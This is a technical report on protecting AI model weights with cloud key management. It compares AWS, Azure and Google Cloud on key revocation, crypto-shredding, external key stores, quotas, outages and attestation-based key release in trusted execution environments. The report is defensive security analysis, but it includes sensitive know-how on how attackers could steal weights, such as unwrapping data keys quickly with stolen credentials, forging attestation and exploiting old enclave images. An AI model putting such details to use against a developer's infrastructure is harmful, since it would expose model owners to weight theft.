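AWS and Microsoft both have an interest in customers trusting them with keys, but they don't earn more from the option they recommend. AWS charges the same for an external key as for an ordinary one, and Microsoft adds no surcharge.

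Most advocates of customer-held keys are companies that sell key managers. Entrust's *Taking Control of Cloud Encryption* (2026) argues that customers need to know where their data is, who can access it, and which countries' authorities have influence over it. It also says customers need evidence of their control to show auditors. Fortanix, another seller, emphasizes detailed logs that help customers comply with European data protection law, including the Schrems II ruling. That ruling limits transfers of personal data out of the European Union, so it has little bearing on model weights.

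Fortanix doesn't dispute that AWS protects keys well, and says its own product adds separation of duties and access control from outside AWS. On this point, cloud providers and sellers of external key managers disagree less than their advertising suggests. AWS is right that moving a key out of its HSMs doesn't make the key harder to copy, and a key manager without an HSM could make it easier. But "equally secure" is too strong, because an administrator who can rewrite the key policy can decrypt weights encrypted under an ordinary key, but may be blocked by a well-configured proxy.

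If a developer is mainly concerned about an intruder in its own cloud accounts, a separate key account and a resource control policy provide most of the protection of an external key with far less work. An external key makes more sense if the developer doesn't want its cloud provider to be able to decrypt stored weights on its own. That developer also has to protect the plaintext weights on the provider's machines, because no key manager can protect them once it has released the data keys.

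## When a key is revoked, lost or unreachable

A developer that controls the wrapping key can stop its cloud provider from decrypting the weights. This only prevents future decryptions, so it doesn't help if the weights were stolen after being decrypted. Controlling the key also means that a mistake or a broken network connection can lock the developer out of its own model.

### Disabling, disconnecting and deleting on AWS

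AWS offers several ways to make a key unusable, and most of them are reversible:

| Action | How soon new decryptions fail | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Disable a key | Usually within seconds | Enable it again |
| Disconnect an external key store | About five minutes | Reconnect it |
| Delete imported key material | Immediately | Import the same material again |
| Schedule a key's deletion | Usually within seconds | Cancel within the waiting period of 7 to 30 days; impossible afterwards |

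Disabling a key suits most emergencies. AWS's *Enable and disable keys* says a disabled key stops working as soon as the change has spread through the system. This normally takes a few seconds at most, but sometimes several minutes, according to *Amazon KMS eventual consistency*.

AWS's *Disconnect an external key store* explains that disconnecting an external key store is slower but affects every key in it. The developer can probably act faster by configuring its own proxy to refuse all requests.

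AWS describes a routine for imported key material that could suit retired models. The developer imports the key material, uploads the files and then deletes the material from AWS. Nobody can read the files until the developer imports the same material again. Imported material can also expire on a date the developer set and may have forgotten, so AWS provides a countdown that can trigger an alarm.

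Deletion is the only permanent action in the table. According to AWS, the waiting period is 30 days by default and may run up to 24 hours over. If an intruder schedules a weights key for deletion, the developer still has at least a week to notice and cancel. AWS suggests an alarm for attempts to use a key awaiting deletion. That would work for a model in service, but nobody is likely to load an old checkpoint in that time, so the developer also needs an alarm for the scheduling, which AWS logs.

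Rotating a key doesn't revoke anything. When AWS KMS rotates a key, it keeps the earlier versions so that it can still unwrap the data keys it wrapped with them.

### The same actions on Google Cloud

On Google Cloud, removing a permission takes effect faster than disabling a key. According to Google's *Cloud KMS resource consistency*, a disabled key version typically stays usable for up to a minute, and in exceptional cases for several hours. Permission changes take effect within seconds, so the developer should remove the permission first and then disable the key.

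Google also delays the destruction of keys, by 30 days by default, according to Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions*. The delay can be as short as 24 hours, or zero for keys that only accept imported material. But Google Cloud's *Key version states* says customers can set the delay only when they create the key. An intruder therefore can't shorten it for a key that already protects model weights.

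### Revocation as an emergency stop

Suppose that a thief has stolen the credentials of the Inference role, and the developer responds by disabling the wrapping key. The effect depends on what the thief and the machines already have:

| What exists at that moment | What disabling the key does |
|---|---|
| Encrypted files with wrapped data keys | Nobody can decrypt them |
| Data keys that a cloud service has cached | The service can keep decrypting until its cache expires |
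| An encrypted disk attached to a running machine | The disk stays readable until someone detaches it |
| Weights in the memory of the processors that run the model | The model keeps running until a restart |
| Unwrapped data keys that the thief has copied | Nothing |
| Plaintext weights that the thief has copied | Nothing |

AWS says its services cache data keys for between 5 minutes and 24 hours. It says S3 caches them for a few minutes, and only when Bucket Keys are switched on.

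Attached disks can stay readable for much longer, as AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains for Amazon EBS, which provides disks for virtual machines. When a machine attaches an encrypted disk, AWS unwraps the disk's data key and keeps it in separate hardware, which decrypts what the machine reads and encrypts what it writes. AWS doesn't need the wrapping key again until someone detaches and reattaches the disk. An inference server that copied the weights to such a disk could go on reading them for months after the developer disabled the wrapping key.

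If the developer uses client-side encryption, the thief can get every data key before any security team can react. This takes 4,000 unwrap requests, and AWS allows 1,800 per second even for an external key store, so the thief needs just over two seconds. After that, only the storage permissions prevent the thief from taking files they haven't yet copied. The developer has to block access to the bucket as well, then re-encrypt the files under new data keys before reopening it.

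Revocation works better when S3 does the decrypting, because the thief receives decrypted files but never the data key. At 10 gigabits per second, downloading a 2-terabyte model stored as 4,000 files takes about 27 minutes. If the developer disables the key after ten minutes, and Bucket Keys are off, the thief has about 1,500 files and can't get any more. That might still be too many, since RAND thinks a quarter of the weights of some models could be dangerous.

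Revocation is therefore only a partial emergency stop. It reliably protects ciphertext whose data keys nobody has unwrapped, and it can interrupt a theft through S3, but it can't recall weights or data keys that have already been copied out. It also prevents the developer's own inference servers from reloading the model, so people may hesitate to revoke the key. Removing only the stolen role from the key policy disrupts less if the legitimate servers can switch to a new role.

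### Destroying weights by destroying their key

A developer may want to get rid of a model permanently, for example because it turned out to be dangerous. Deleting the files means finding every copy, whereas destroying the wrapping key makes all the copies that depend on it unreadable at once, including forgotten backups and ciphertext stolen years earlier. This is known as crypto-shredding. AWS uses the term for external keys, saying that if a customer permanently withdraws the key, any ciphertext in AWS is "effectively crypto-shredded".

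The method fails if anyone still has a usable key. A thief might have an unwrapped data key, or a backup might be protected by a different wrapping key. AWS KMS keeps no record of what a key has encrypted, so the developer has to work that out from logs before relying on the deletion.

Copies of a deleted wrapping key may also survive. If the key was in a CloudHSM key store, backups of the cluster may still contain it, and the developer has to delete those as well. On Google Cloud, someone who has the original material of an imported key can import it again after the key is destroyed and decrypt the data. AWS prevents this for the symmetric keys that wrap data keys. It ties each wrapped data key to one KMS key, so a new KMS key with the same material can't unwrap it.

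Crypto-shredding also leaves the ciphertext intact, so it protects the weights only until someone breaks the cipher. Developers should still delete the copies they know about.

### Losing an external key

The developer can also lose access to its own weights by accident. AWS keeps several copies of an ordinary wrapping key, but the developer alone is responsible for an external one. If that key is lost, nobody can remove the outer layer of encryption from the data keys, so the stored weights are permanently unreadable.

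The weights depend on both the external key and the KMS key in AWS, and losing either means losing the weights, so backing up the external key doesn't fully protect them. The KMS key contains the inner key, and AWS can't recreate it after deletion, even for a customer who still has the external key. Closing the key account also makes its keys inaccessible, so an organization-wide rule should limit who can close it.

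Google Cloud's *Reference architectures for Cloud External Key Manager* recommends keeping backups of external keys in several physical locations, with offline copies of the most valuable keys. It also advises customers to build a delay into key deletion, since their key manager may not enforce a waiting period as a cloud KMS does. Each backup is another copy that an attacker could steal, as happened with the key LastPass kept in its engineers' vaults. Splitting the backup into shares, as Azure does with its security domain, reduces that risk.

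The developer may have one last chance to recover the model if inference servers are still running when someone discovers the loss. Those servers keep the weights in memory even without the key, which makes revocation a poor emergency stop but allows recovery here. The developer should save the weights under a new key before anyone restarts a machine.

### Two million requests

A key can also be too slow to reach, even when it is intact and access is permitted. If 500 machines start at once and each reads all 4,000 files, with a separate unwrap request for every read, they send 2 million requests.

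AWS's *Request quotas* sets a limit of 1,800 requests per second for each CloudHSM or external key store, so these requests would take at least 18.5 minutes. If each machine needed only one unwrap, all 500 would finish in about 0.3 seconds. Here is the same calculation for other keys, using the default limits from AWS and from Google Cloud's *Quotas*:

| Where the wrapping key is | Requests per second | 2 million unwraps | 500 unwraps |
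|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS, Northern Virginia | 100,000 | 20 seconds | Under 0.01 seconds |
| AWS KMS, London | 10,000 | 3.3 minutes | 0.05 seconds |
| AWS CloudHSM or external key store | 1,800 | 18.5 minutes | 0.3 seconds |
| Google Cloud KMS, software-protected | 1,000 | 33 minutes | 0.5 seconds |
| Google Cloud HSM | 500 | 67 minutes | 1 second |
| Google Cloud EKM | 100 | 5.6 hours | 5 seconds |

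Google states its limits in tokens, and an unwrap with any of these keys uses 100 tokens. Since February 2026, it has let customers exceed the limits for software-protected and HSM keys when it has spare capacity, so the times for those keys may be shorter, but it strictly enforces the limit for external keys. AWS marks the limit for external key stores as not adjustable, although the introduction to the same page lists only the CloudHSM limit as not adjustable.

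The request limit for a CloudHSM or external key store applies to the whole store, whichever account the requests come from, so a faulty training job could use up the capacity that inference servers need. Google counts all requests against the project that contains the key, which has much the same effect.

A developer could spread the data keys over several external key stores. AWS allows ten custom key stores per account in each region, which would raise the limit to 18,000 requests per second and cut the 18.5 minutes to just under two. But the developer's own equipment would have to handle ten times the load. Encrypting all 4,000 files with one data key solves the problem without extra equipment. It makes theft only slightly easier, because a thief needs one unwrap instead of 4,000, and 4,000 took only two seconds.

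### Deadlines and distance

AWS KMS waits 250 milliseconds for an external key store proxy to respond. If no response arrives, it tries once more, and after a second failure it returns an error with an instruction not to retry. Software that follows this instruction will stop trying to load the model, so the developer needs another way to restart the load.

AWS's *Create an external key store* recommends placing the key manager close enough to the AWS region for a network round trip of 35 milliseconds or less. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the key manager can be at most 3,500 kilometers away, and in practice must be much closer. A 35-millisecond round trip leaves 215 milliseconds for the proxy and the key manager to process the request.

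AWS also recommends that both be able to handle 1,800 requests per second. An undersized proxy fails abruptly. If 1,800 requests arrive each second and the proxy can process only 1,000, the queue grows by 800 requests per second. After about a third of a second, new requests wait longer than 250 milliseconds and start to fail. Retries then add to the load.

Google Cloud gives a deadline of 150 milliseconds but no target for the round trip. It recommends running the key manager as close as possible to the region that uses it.

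### Service guarantees

Providers promise much less for keys that they don't fully control:

| Wrapping key | Guaranteed availability | Downtime this allows in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS, standard or imported | 99.999% | 26 seconds |
| AWS CloudHSM or external key store | None | No limit |
| Google Cloud KMS or Cloud HSM, for requests by service accounts | 99.99% | 4 minutes |
| Google Cloud KMS or Cloud HSM, for requests directly from a customer's application | 99.95% | 22 minutes |
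| Google Cloud EKM | 99.9% | 43 minutes |

The figures for AWS come from AWS. Its guarantees for services that store data, such as S3, also exclude data encrypted under an external key. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service and Cloud HSM Service Level Agreement (SLA)* covers keys inside Google's cloud. It gives two figures, and it isn't obvious which applies to an inference server that calls Cloud KMS directly using a service account (Google's term for a program's identity).

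Under Google Cloud's *Cloud External Key Manager Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, errors in communicating with the customer's key manager may not count as downtime. The guarantee therefore covers Google's side of the connection but may not cover the customer's side, which is more likely to fail.

### Two outages on Google Cloud

Key services inside the cloud fail too. Google Cloud's *Service Health* lists an outage in its us-east1 region on July 18, 2025, that affected Cloud KMS, Cloud HSM and Cloud EKM for 1 hour and 58 minutes. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* reproduces a notice, apparently about the same outage, in which Google blamed a procedural error during planned hardware maintenance. Having their own key managers did not protect customers with external keys, because their requests still had to go through Google.

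Google Cloud (2026) reported that many services in its us-west1 region had errors and delays for 2 hours and 22 minutes on August 20, 2026. Its status history lists Cloud KMS among the affected services.

During outages like these, inference servers that have already loaded the model can keep running it. But servers that restart can't reload it, and the developer can't add servers to meet demand. Customers get little compensation. If every request in a project failed for those 118 minutes in July 2025, the project's availability for the month was 99.74%, which entitled the customer to 10% off its bill for the key service.

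### More key managers

The usual protection against a failed key manager is a second one with the same keys. AWS recommends at least two. If each works 99.9% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for less than three seconds a month on average. But a faulty update or a power cut can stop both, so Google Cloud advises changing one at a time and giving them separate power supplies.

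Extra key managers keep the service running and can shorten the distance to each region, but they don't raise the cloud's request limits. They also put the wrapping key in more places. For keys that serve several regions, Google recommends at least two locations, with two replicas in each and three machines per replica. The developer then has to guard at least twelve machines that can unwrap the data keys.

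Revocation also becomes harder, because the developer has to cut off access on every replica. Google suggests that changes should normally spread as slowly as security and convenience allow, so that a mistake doesn't take down the whole system, but it makes an exception for restoring access after an error. A developer that relies on revocation also needs an exception for withdrawing access, so that the withdrawal takes effect everywhere at once.

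The developer should also check what the key manager needs to start. AWS warns of circular dependencies. For example, if the proxy runs on a machine whose disk is encrypted under a key in the same external key store, the machine needs the proxy to unlock its disk, but the proxy can't run until the disk is unlocked. This fault may go unnoticed until the machine first restarts.

### Caching data keys

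A cache reduces the load on the key manager and the machines' dependence on it. A server could unwrap the 4,000 data keys once and pass them to all 500 machines. Unwrapping them takes about two seconds with an AWS external key store, or 40 seconds with Google Cloud EKM. The cache has to be on a separate server, because a machine that restarts loses the contents of its memory.

That server then controls access to the data keys, in place of the KMS and the proxy. An intruder who takes over the server can read all the keys, and neither the KMS log nor the proxy's log will show which machines received them.

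Caching data keys for longer protects against outages but can delay the effect of disabling a key. A three-hour cache would have let a developer keep loading the weights during either of the Google outages. It would also let machines keep loading them for up to three hours after the developer disabled the key, unless someone cleared the cache.

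## Releasing keys only to verified machines

Every arrangement so far releases the data keys based on the caller's identity. The KMS handles a request from the Inference role the same way whether it comes from an inference server or from a thief with the server's credentials. Moving the keys to a separate account or an external key store doesn't change this, because some machine must still be able to request them.

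The large clouds offer a second check. The KMS can require attestation, the hardware's signed evidence of what is running, and release a data key only to code that the developer has approved. A thief who copies the role's credentials to a laptop can't get the key, because the laptop can't produce that evidence.

The approved code runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which shields its memory from the machine's operator. Without that isolation, an administrator could let the approved code fetch the data key and then read the key from memory.

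### An attested release, step by step

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) contains a reference design for this exchange. (Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, is an AI security company.) For one file of the 2-terabyte model, it works like this:

1. The developer builds the software image that will load the model and computes its measurement, a cryptographic hash that changes if anyone alters the image. An administrator of the key account puts the measurement in the key policy.
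2. When an inference server starts, its hardware measures the software that it actually loads.
3. The software in the TEE creates a temporary key pair. The hardware signs an attestation document that contains the measurement and the public key.
4. The software sends this document to the KMS with the file's wrapped data key.
5. The KMS verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the policy. If they match, it unwraps the data key and encrypts it with the public key from the document.
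6. The software recovers the data key with its private key, which never leaves the TEE, and decrypts the file.

The temporary key pair matters because the attestation document isn't secret. An intruder elsewhere on the machine could copy it and send it to the KMS, but couldn't read the reply.

A key policy can require both a role and a measurement. The table shows what the measurement adds, assuming client-side encryption and an attacker who already has the encrypted files:

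| Can this attacker get the data keys? | Policy requires a role | Policy requires a role and a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Thief who has copied the role's credentials | Yes | No |
| Administrator of the workload account | Yes, by using the role | Only through a flaw in the approved code or the isolation |
| Intruder who runs their own code inside the TEE | Yes | Yes |
| Administrator of the key account | Yes, by changing the policy | Yes, by changing the policy |

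The main gain is in the second row, since most of the danger in the three-account arrangement is in the workload account. But this gain holds only if the approved image gives administrators no way to log in. If engineers can open a command line on the server, the measurement will still match and they can still read the weights.

### AWS: enclaves and whole machines

AWS KMS accepts attestation from two sources. The first is Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated environments that a customer creates on a virtual machine. The second is NitroTPM, which AWS says extends similar attestation to the virtual machine itself. In September 2025, AWS made attestation generally available for whole machines, including those with GPUs, the processors that run most large AI models (AWS, 2025). Before then, customers could configure a machine to shut out their own administrators, but they couldn't verify that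 a given machine had that configuration.

For an enclave, the statement that lets inference servers load weights could look like this, following a sample by AWS:

```json
{
  "Sid": "LoadWeightsInEnclave",
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::444455556666:role/Inference"},
  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {"StringEqualsIgnoreCase":
    {"kms:RecipientAttestation:ImageSha384": "MEASUREMENT"}}
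}
```

AWS tells customers to verify a whole machine using other measurements, which the machine records as it starts. According to AWS, when a request includes an attestation document, KMS leaves the plaintext field of its reply empty and returns only ciphertext for the attested machine.

Like other conditions, a required measurement restricts only the policy statement that contains it, so a second statement without it can still allow decryption. Prowler, a security scanner, therefore checks every statement that allows decryption with a key meant only for verified machines. A "Deny" statement for decryption requests that lack the right measurement would be safer.

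AWS doesn't list re-encryption among the KMS operations that can return an encrypted reply to an attested machine. A role with permission to re-encrypt could perhaps move a data key to another wrapping key without any attestation, so the policy shouldn't allow it. The attestation check also requires client-side encryption, because the inference server can't present its evidence when S3 does the decrypting.

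AWS runs the KMS, the machines and the system that signs the evidence, so the developer has to trust AWS with all three. AWS has tried to justify that trust. An AWS timeline (2026) lists an independent review of its Nitro security claims in 2023 and, in 2026, a component formally verified to isolate virtual machines from each other.

### Azure: releasing the wrapping key itself

Azure's version differs in that the vault releases a key from its HSM to an attested TEE, as Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* explains. The developer must make the key exportable and give it a release policy when creating it. Microsoft's attestation service checks the hardware's evidence and issues a token with claims about the machine, such as the type of TEE. According to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar*, the vault compares these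 claims with the policy and encrypts the key with the TEE's RSA public key.

Releasing the wrapping key itself has the same drawback as the master key in CryptoTensors. An attacker who breaks into the TEE could copy the key and decrypt future checkpoints too, and the vault's log would show only one release. On AWS, the same attacker gets only the data keys that the machine requests. An Azure developer can limit the damage by using a separate wrapping key for each model and a new one for each series of checkpoints.

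Microsoft now builds a security module, Azure Integrated HSM, into every new Azure server. Software on the server can use the keys in the module, which is designed to keep them out of the memory of both the host and the virtual machine. A developer could presumably keep a released wrapping key in the module instead of in ordinary memory.

Microsoft's description of the result as customer control "enforced by silicon, not policy" is too strong. As with any HSM, an intruder who controls the software can still use the key without copying it. The weights also have to leave the module's protection to reach a GPU. The preview Microsoft described covered D and E series virtual machines, which don't have GPUs.

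### Google Cloud: a token for the program

On Google Cloud, Confidential Space runs a program on a virtual machine with encrypted memory and gives the program a signed token describing the machine and the software. The program presents this token to the service that controls the key. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes*, that service can be outside Google Cloud, and support for AWS resources became generally available in March 2025. A developer could therefore run a model on Google's machines and keep its wrapping key in an AWS key account.

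The token shows whether the machine runs the production or the debug version of Google's software, and whether Google still supports that version. The developer should check both, since a debug version may let an administrator look inside the machine. Since May 2026, customers have also been able to choose Intel instead of Google to verify the evidence, so they no longer need to rely on the company that runs the machines to vouch for them.

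### Which accelerators work in 2026

Large models run on accelerators (GPUs or similar AI chips), so a TEE that covers only the main processor leaves the weights exposed as soon as they reach the accelerator. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a survey of public documentation from early 2026, found on-chip TEE support only in NVIDIA's GPUs. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's Instinct chips appeared to lack it.

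With an NVIDIA GPU, the TEE on the main processor encrypts the weights before sending them to the GPU. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a protected region of the GPU's memory, where hardware firewalls keep out the host's operating system and the cloud's administrators.

The three clouds support very different machines:

| Cloud | Accelerator machines that can use attested key release | Main limitation |
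|---|---|---|
| AWS | NVIDIA GPU machines up to the P6 series; Trainium2 and Inferentia2 machines | The evidence covers the virtual machine's software, not a TEE on the chip |
| Azure | NCCads H100 v5 series, with NVIDIA H100 GPUs | Older generation of GPU |
| Google Cloud | One machine type with a single NVIDIA H100 | No TPUs and no clusters |

The AWS list comes from AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances*. Microsoft says its TEE spans the AMD processor and the attached H100. Google's Confidential Space has supported the H100 machine since April 2026. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists a second type of confidential GPU machine, the G4. According to the same document, customers can't attach TPUs to confidential machines or combine confidential GPU machines into clusters.

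Google's limits rule out a frontier model. Each H100 on these machines has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 2-terabyte model needs at least 25 of them just to hold its weights, or at least 7 if the weights are stored at 4 bits each. A 65-gigabyte model such as Qwen3-32B would fit on one H100.

Of the three approaches, only AWS's clearly covers the range and size of machines that frontier developers use. It protects well against an intruder in the developer's own accounts, but it depends on AWS to isolate the machine. On-chip TEEs matter more to a developer who wants protection from the cloud provider.

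This also affects developers who use several kinds of chip. According to elsiejang1, Anthropic runs models on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, and weights are only as secure as the least secure chip they run on. If a key policy accepts one machine without attestation, an attacker can target that machine.

### Anthropic's published design

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe principles for such a system, but don't say whether Anthropic uses it. The design has three parties: the model's owner, the users who send it data, and the service provider that supplies the machines. Each treats the others as possible attackers. The design assumes an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host machine and the storage buckets.

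The owner encrypts the finished weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. On the host, a loader program outside the TEE starts the protected software and passes it the encrypted files through a narrow channel. The protected software obtains the data key by attested release, decrypts the weights and runs the model. It contains no secrets of its own, so everyone involved can inspect its code, and the developer can reuse it for many models.

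Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the KMS:

| Where the KMS runs | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the provider's own key service | Built-in support for attestation | An administrator can edit the policy, and the provider could bypass it |
| On a machine that the developer controls | No policy that an intruder in the cloud account can edit | The developer must secure the keys and the connection, and check attestations correctly |
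| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | It is hard to build, and some TEEs have no permanent storage |

One weakness is that an attacker who takes over the developer's AWS administrator account could find the encrypted weights and edit the key policy to allow decryption. A separate key account stops that attack if the intruder controls only the weights account. If the intruder also gets into the key account, the separation no longer helps, and neither does attestation, because the intruder can remove the measurement requirement from the key policy. Attested release therefore needs a well-guarded key account at least as much as ordinary release does.

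For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline until someone needs to load the weights. Even a model in constant use needs its key only when a server starts, so running servers could continue, but a server that crashed at night would have to wait for someone to bring the KMS online.

Wherever the KMS is, an attacker who compromises the build system can insert malicious code before anyone measures the image. If the build process produces identical output every time, several parties can guard against this by building the software independently and comparing the results.

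### RAND's SL4 and the central key account

None of the clouds' standard services meets RAND's fourth security level on a literal reading. RAND asks for TEEs "when available" and sets three conditions:

- The TEE protects against physical attacks.
- A key generated within the TEE, and stored only there, encrypts the weights.
- The TEE runs only audited, signed code, which outputs nothing except the model's response.

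The second condition conflicts with an ordinary key account. Even if the TEE generates the data key, sending it to a KMS for wrapping creates a copy outside the TEE that the key account can unwrap. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that SL4 effectively requires a KMS inside the TEE.

Taken literally, though, the condition causes practical problems. A TEE without permanent storage loses the key when it restarts, and the developer then loses the weights. A model that runs on 500 machines also needs its key on all of them, so the TEEs have to pass the key to each other.

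A separate key account could still serve the same purpose if it ran its own key service inside TEEs. The service would generate the data keys, keep them in protected memory and release them only to TEEs with approved measurements. This list of measurements would be part of the service's measured code, so an administrator who altered it would create a version with a different measurement, and the running service would not share its keys with that version. Azure Managed HSM already protects its own credentials in a similar way.

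Administrators of such an account could still cut off access by switching the service off, but they couldn't give themselves a key. The developer would still need a safe way to approve new software, such as signatures from several people, and enough instances of the service in different places that they never all fail at once. RAND's wording refers to "the TEE", so it is unclear whether keeping keys in a second TEE would satisfy the requirement. RAND also suspects that standard cloud services can't meet its other SL4 requirements for storing weights.

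### Keeping the weights in special hardware

One of RAND's two options for storing weights at SL5 is a kind of HSM for machine learning. It would protect the weights as an ordinary HSM protects a key, keeping them only inside the device. It would support inference and limited fine-tuning, but its hardware would prevent it from outputting weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. RAND's specification calls for an enclosure at "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, but that standard has only four levels.

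*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, more detailed version of the device, called a "secure weight module". The chip would perform only the operations a transformer (the usual design of a language model) needs for inference, with no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. It would hold the weights in memory that the owner can write only once. Inputs and results would use a separate area, and fixed pathways would keep weights from reaching it. If sensors detected tampering, the chip would erase its secrets.

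They expect a complete module to be several years away. Firms that work on tamper resistance against nation-states estimate that this part alone will take 18 months to 4 years. In a survey, more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked the project eighth in importance and confidential computing fourth. That is some evidence of wider support, but the proposal isn't independent of RAND's original, since several of its authors work at RAND or Irregular.

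Even with a secure weight module, people could still disagree about who should hold the keys. The owner would have to encrypt the weights for delivery and verify that the device is genuine. Gekker and colleagues note that the hardware vendor manages the attestation keys in today's TEEs by default, and that secure weight modules may need a different arrangement. If a vendor could sign evidence for a fake module, it could receive the weights of every developer that trusted its signature.

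*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two approaches that are more radical. One ties a model to the physical quirks of a particular chip, so that a copy doesn't run correctly anywhere else. The other builds the weights permanently into a chip's transistors. Such a chip would need no decryption key, but the developer couldn't update its model or revoke access to it if the chip were stolen. This approach would therefore poorly suit a developer that replaces its models every few months.

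### Physical attacks and forged evidence

Attested release is only as reliable as the hardware's signature. The WireTap attack on Intel's SGX showed that an attacker with physical access can steal the key a machine uses to sign its attestations. The attacker could then sign evidence for an unprotected machine, and a KMS that trusted the signature would send the data key to that machine.

Attestation evidence from a compromised machine could be valid anywhere, so an attacker might not need access to the developer's own servers. They would still need the encrypted weights and the credentials of a permitted role, so developers should keep the checks on roles and networks when they add attestation. The published attacks don't show whether AWS's Nitro system, which has its own attestation, has similar flaws.

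GPU memory is a separate problem because NVIDIA's confidential GPUs control access to it without encrypting it, as Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM*. Someone who could physically probe that memory could read the weights, which stay there for as long as the model runs, in large continuous blocks that are easy to recognize. Cohere, an AI developer that offers TEEs, says in its *Confidential Computing Primer* that data outside the processor is only ever ciphertext, so memory dumps yield nothing useful. That may be true of the main processor's memory, but it isn't true of the memory on these GPUs.

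RAND noted in 2024 that TEEs in GPUs lacked protection against physical attacks, and the 2026 findings suggest that they still lack it. So a developer can't yet meet the first SL4 condition with an ordinary confidential GPU. Jain and colleagues propose scattering the weights around the GPU's memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. They say they aim to make an attack take more effort, and the method wouldn't stop someone who controls the host's software.

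All these attacks need access to the hardware, so attestation is worth having against an intruder in the developer's cloud accounts even if the hardware is imperfect.

### Approved code that leaks

A measurement identifies the code but doesn't show that it is safe. The protected software must read encrypted files, contact the KMS and answer users, and a mistake in any of these functions could let an attacker run their own code inside the TEE. Popular machine learning libraries add a lot of code that the developer didn't write. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend leaving out everything the software doesn't need and auditing the rest.

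Old versions of the loading software are a particular danger. Suppose the developer finds a flaw, deploys a corrected version and adds the new measurement to the key policy, but forgets to remove the old measurement. An attacker in the workload account can start the flawed version, which still passes the check, and exploit it to get the data keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The key account's administrators should remove a measurement as soon as the last server has stopped using it, or immediately if the version has a known flaw.

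Even flawless code has to return the model's answers to users, and an attacker can train another model to imitate those answers. No arrangement of keys addresses this problem, which Gekker and colleagues consider open even for secure weight modules.

### The cost in speed

Jain and colleagues say that TEEs add a delay of roughly 10 to 20%, and that most inference runs without them. If each request occupies a machine for that much longer, a developer with 1,000 machines needs another 100 to 200 to serve the same users. Jain and colleagues were arguing for an alternative that runs at nearly full speed, so they had a reason to stress the delay, but a developer short of GPUs would plausibly hesitate to accept it.

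Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data in use, since releasing the key adds only a small exchange when the model loads. A developer who uses AWS's attestation for whole machines, without a TEE on the GPU, can probably avoid most of it. This setup protects less against AWS itself, but the check against stolen credentials still works.

### Training code that changes every day

Inference suits attestation because the software can stay the same for weeks. Training is harder because researchers change their code daily, and every new image has a new measurement. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that if a change to a running machine persists after a restart, the machine can no longer attest to KMS.

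Someone would then have to edit the key policy every day. Reviewers might stop reading the changes closely, which would make it easier to slip in a malicious one. The developer could instead approve a signing key and accept any image signed with it. AWS seems to allow this through Secure Boot, a feature that checks signatures when a machine starts. But whoever controls the signing key can approve code that copies out the weights, so this key needs as much protection as the wrapping key.

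The hardware is also less ready for training. According to elsiejang1, the H100 generation doesn't support confidential computing for large-scale training, and NVIDIA's next generation is only beginning to address this. Gekker and colleagues say that current efforts focus mainly on inference, although training systems contain equally sensitive material. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave training outside their design. For a developer that can't train inside a TEE, they suggest hardening the training machines, encrypting the finished model, and then destroying the unencrypted weights.

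Attestation would add little protection to training while researchers can run whatever code they like on the weights. It would be more practical to let ordinary training jobs save checkpoints without permission to decrypt them, as in the sample key policy, and have a small, stable program handle the rarer task of resuming from one. The key policy could then require that program's measurement for decryption. The weights would still be in plaintext in the training machines' memory, which is another reason to split the workload account.
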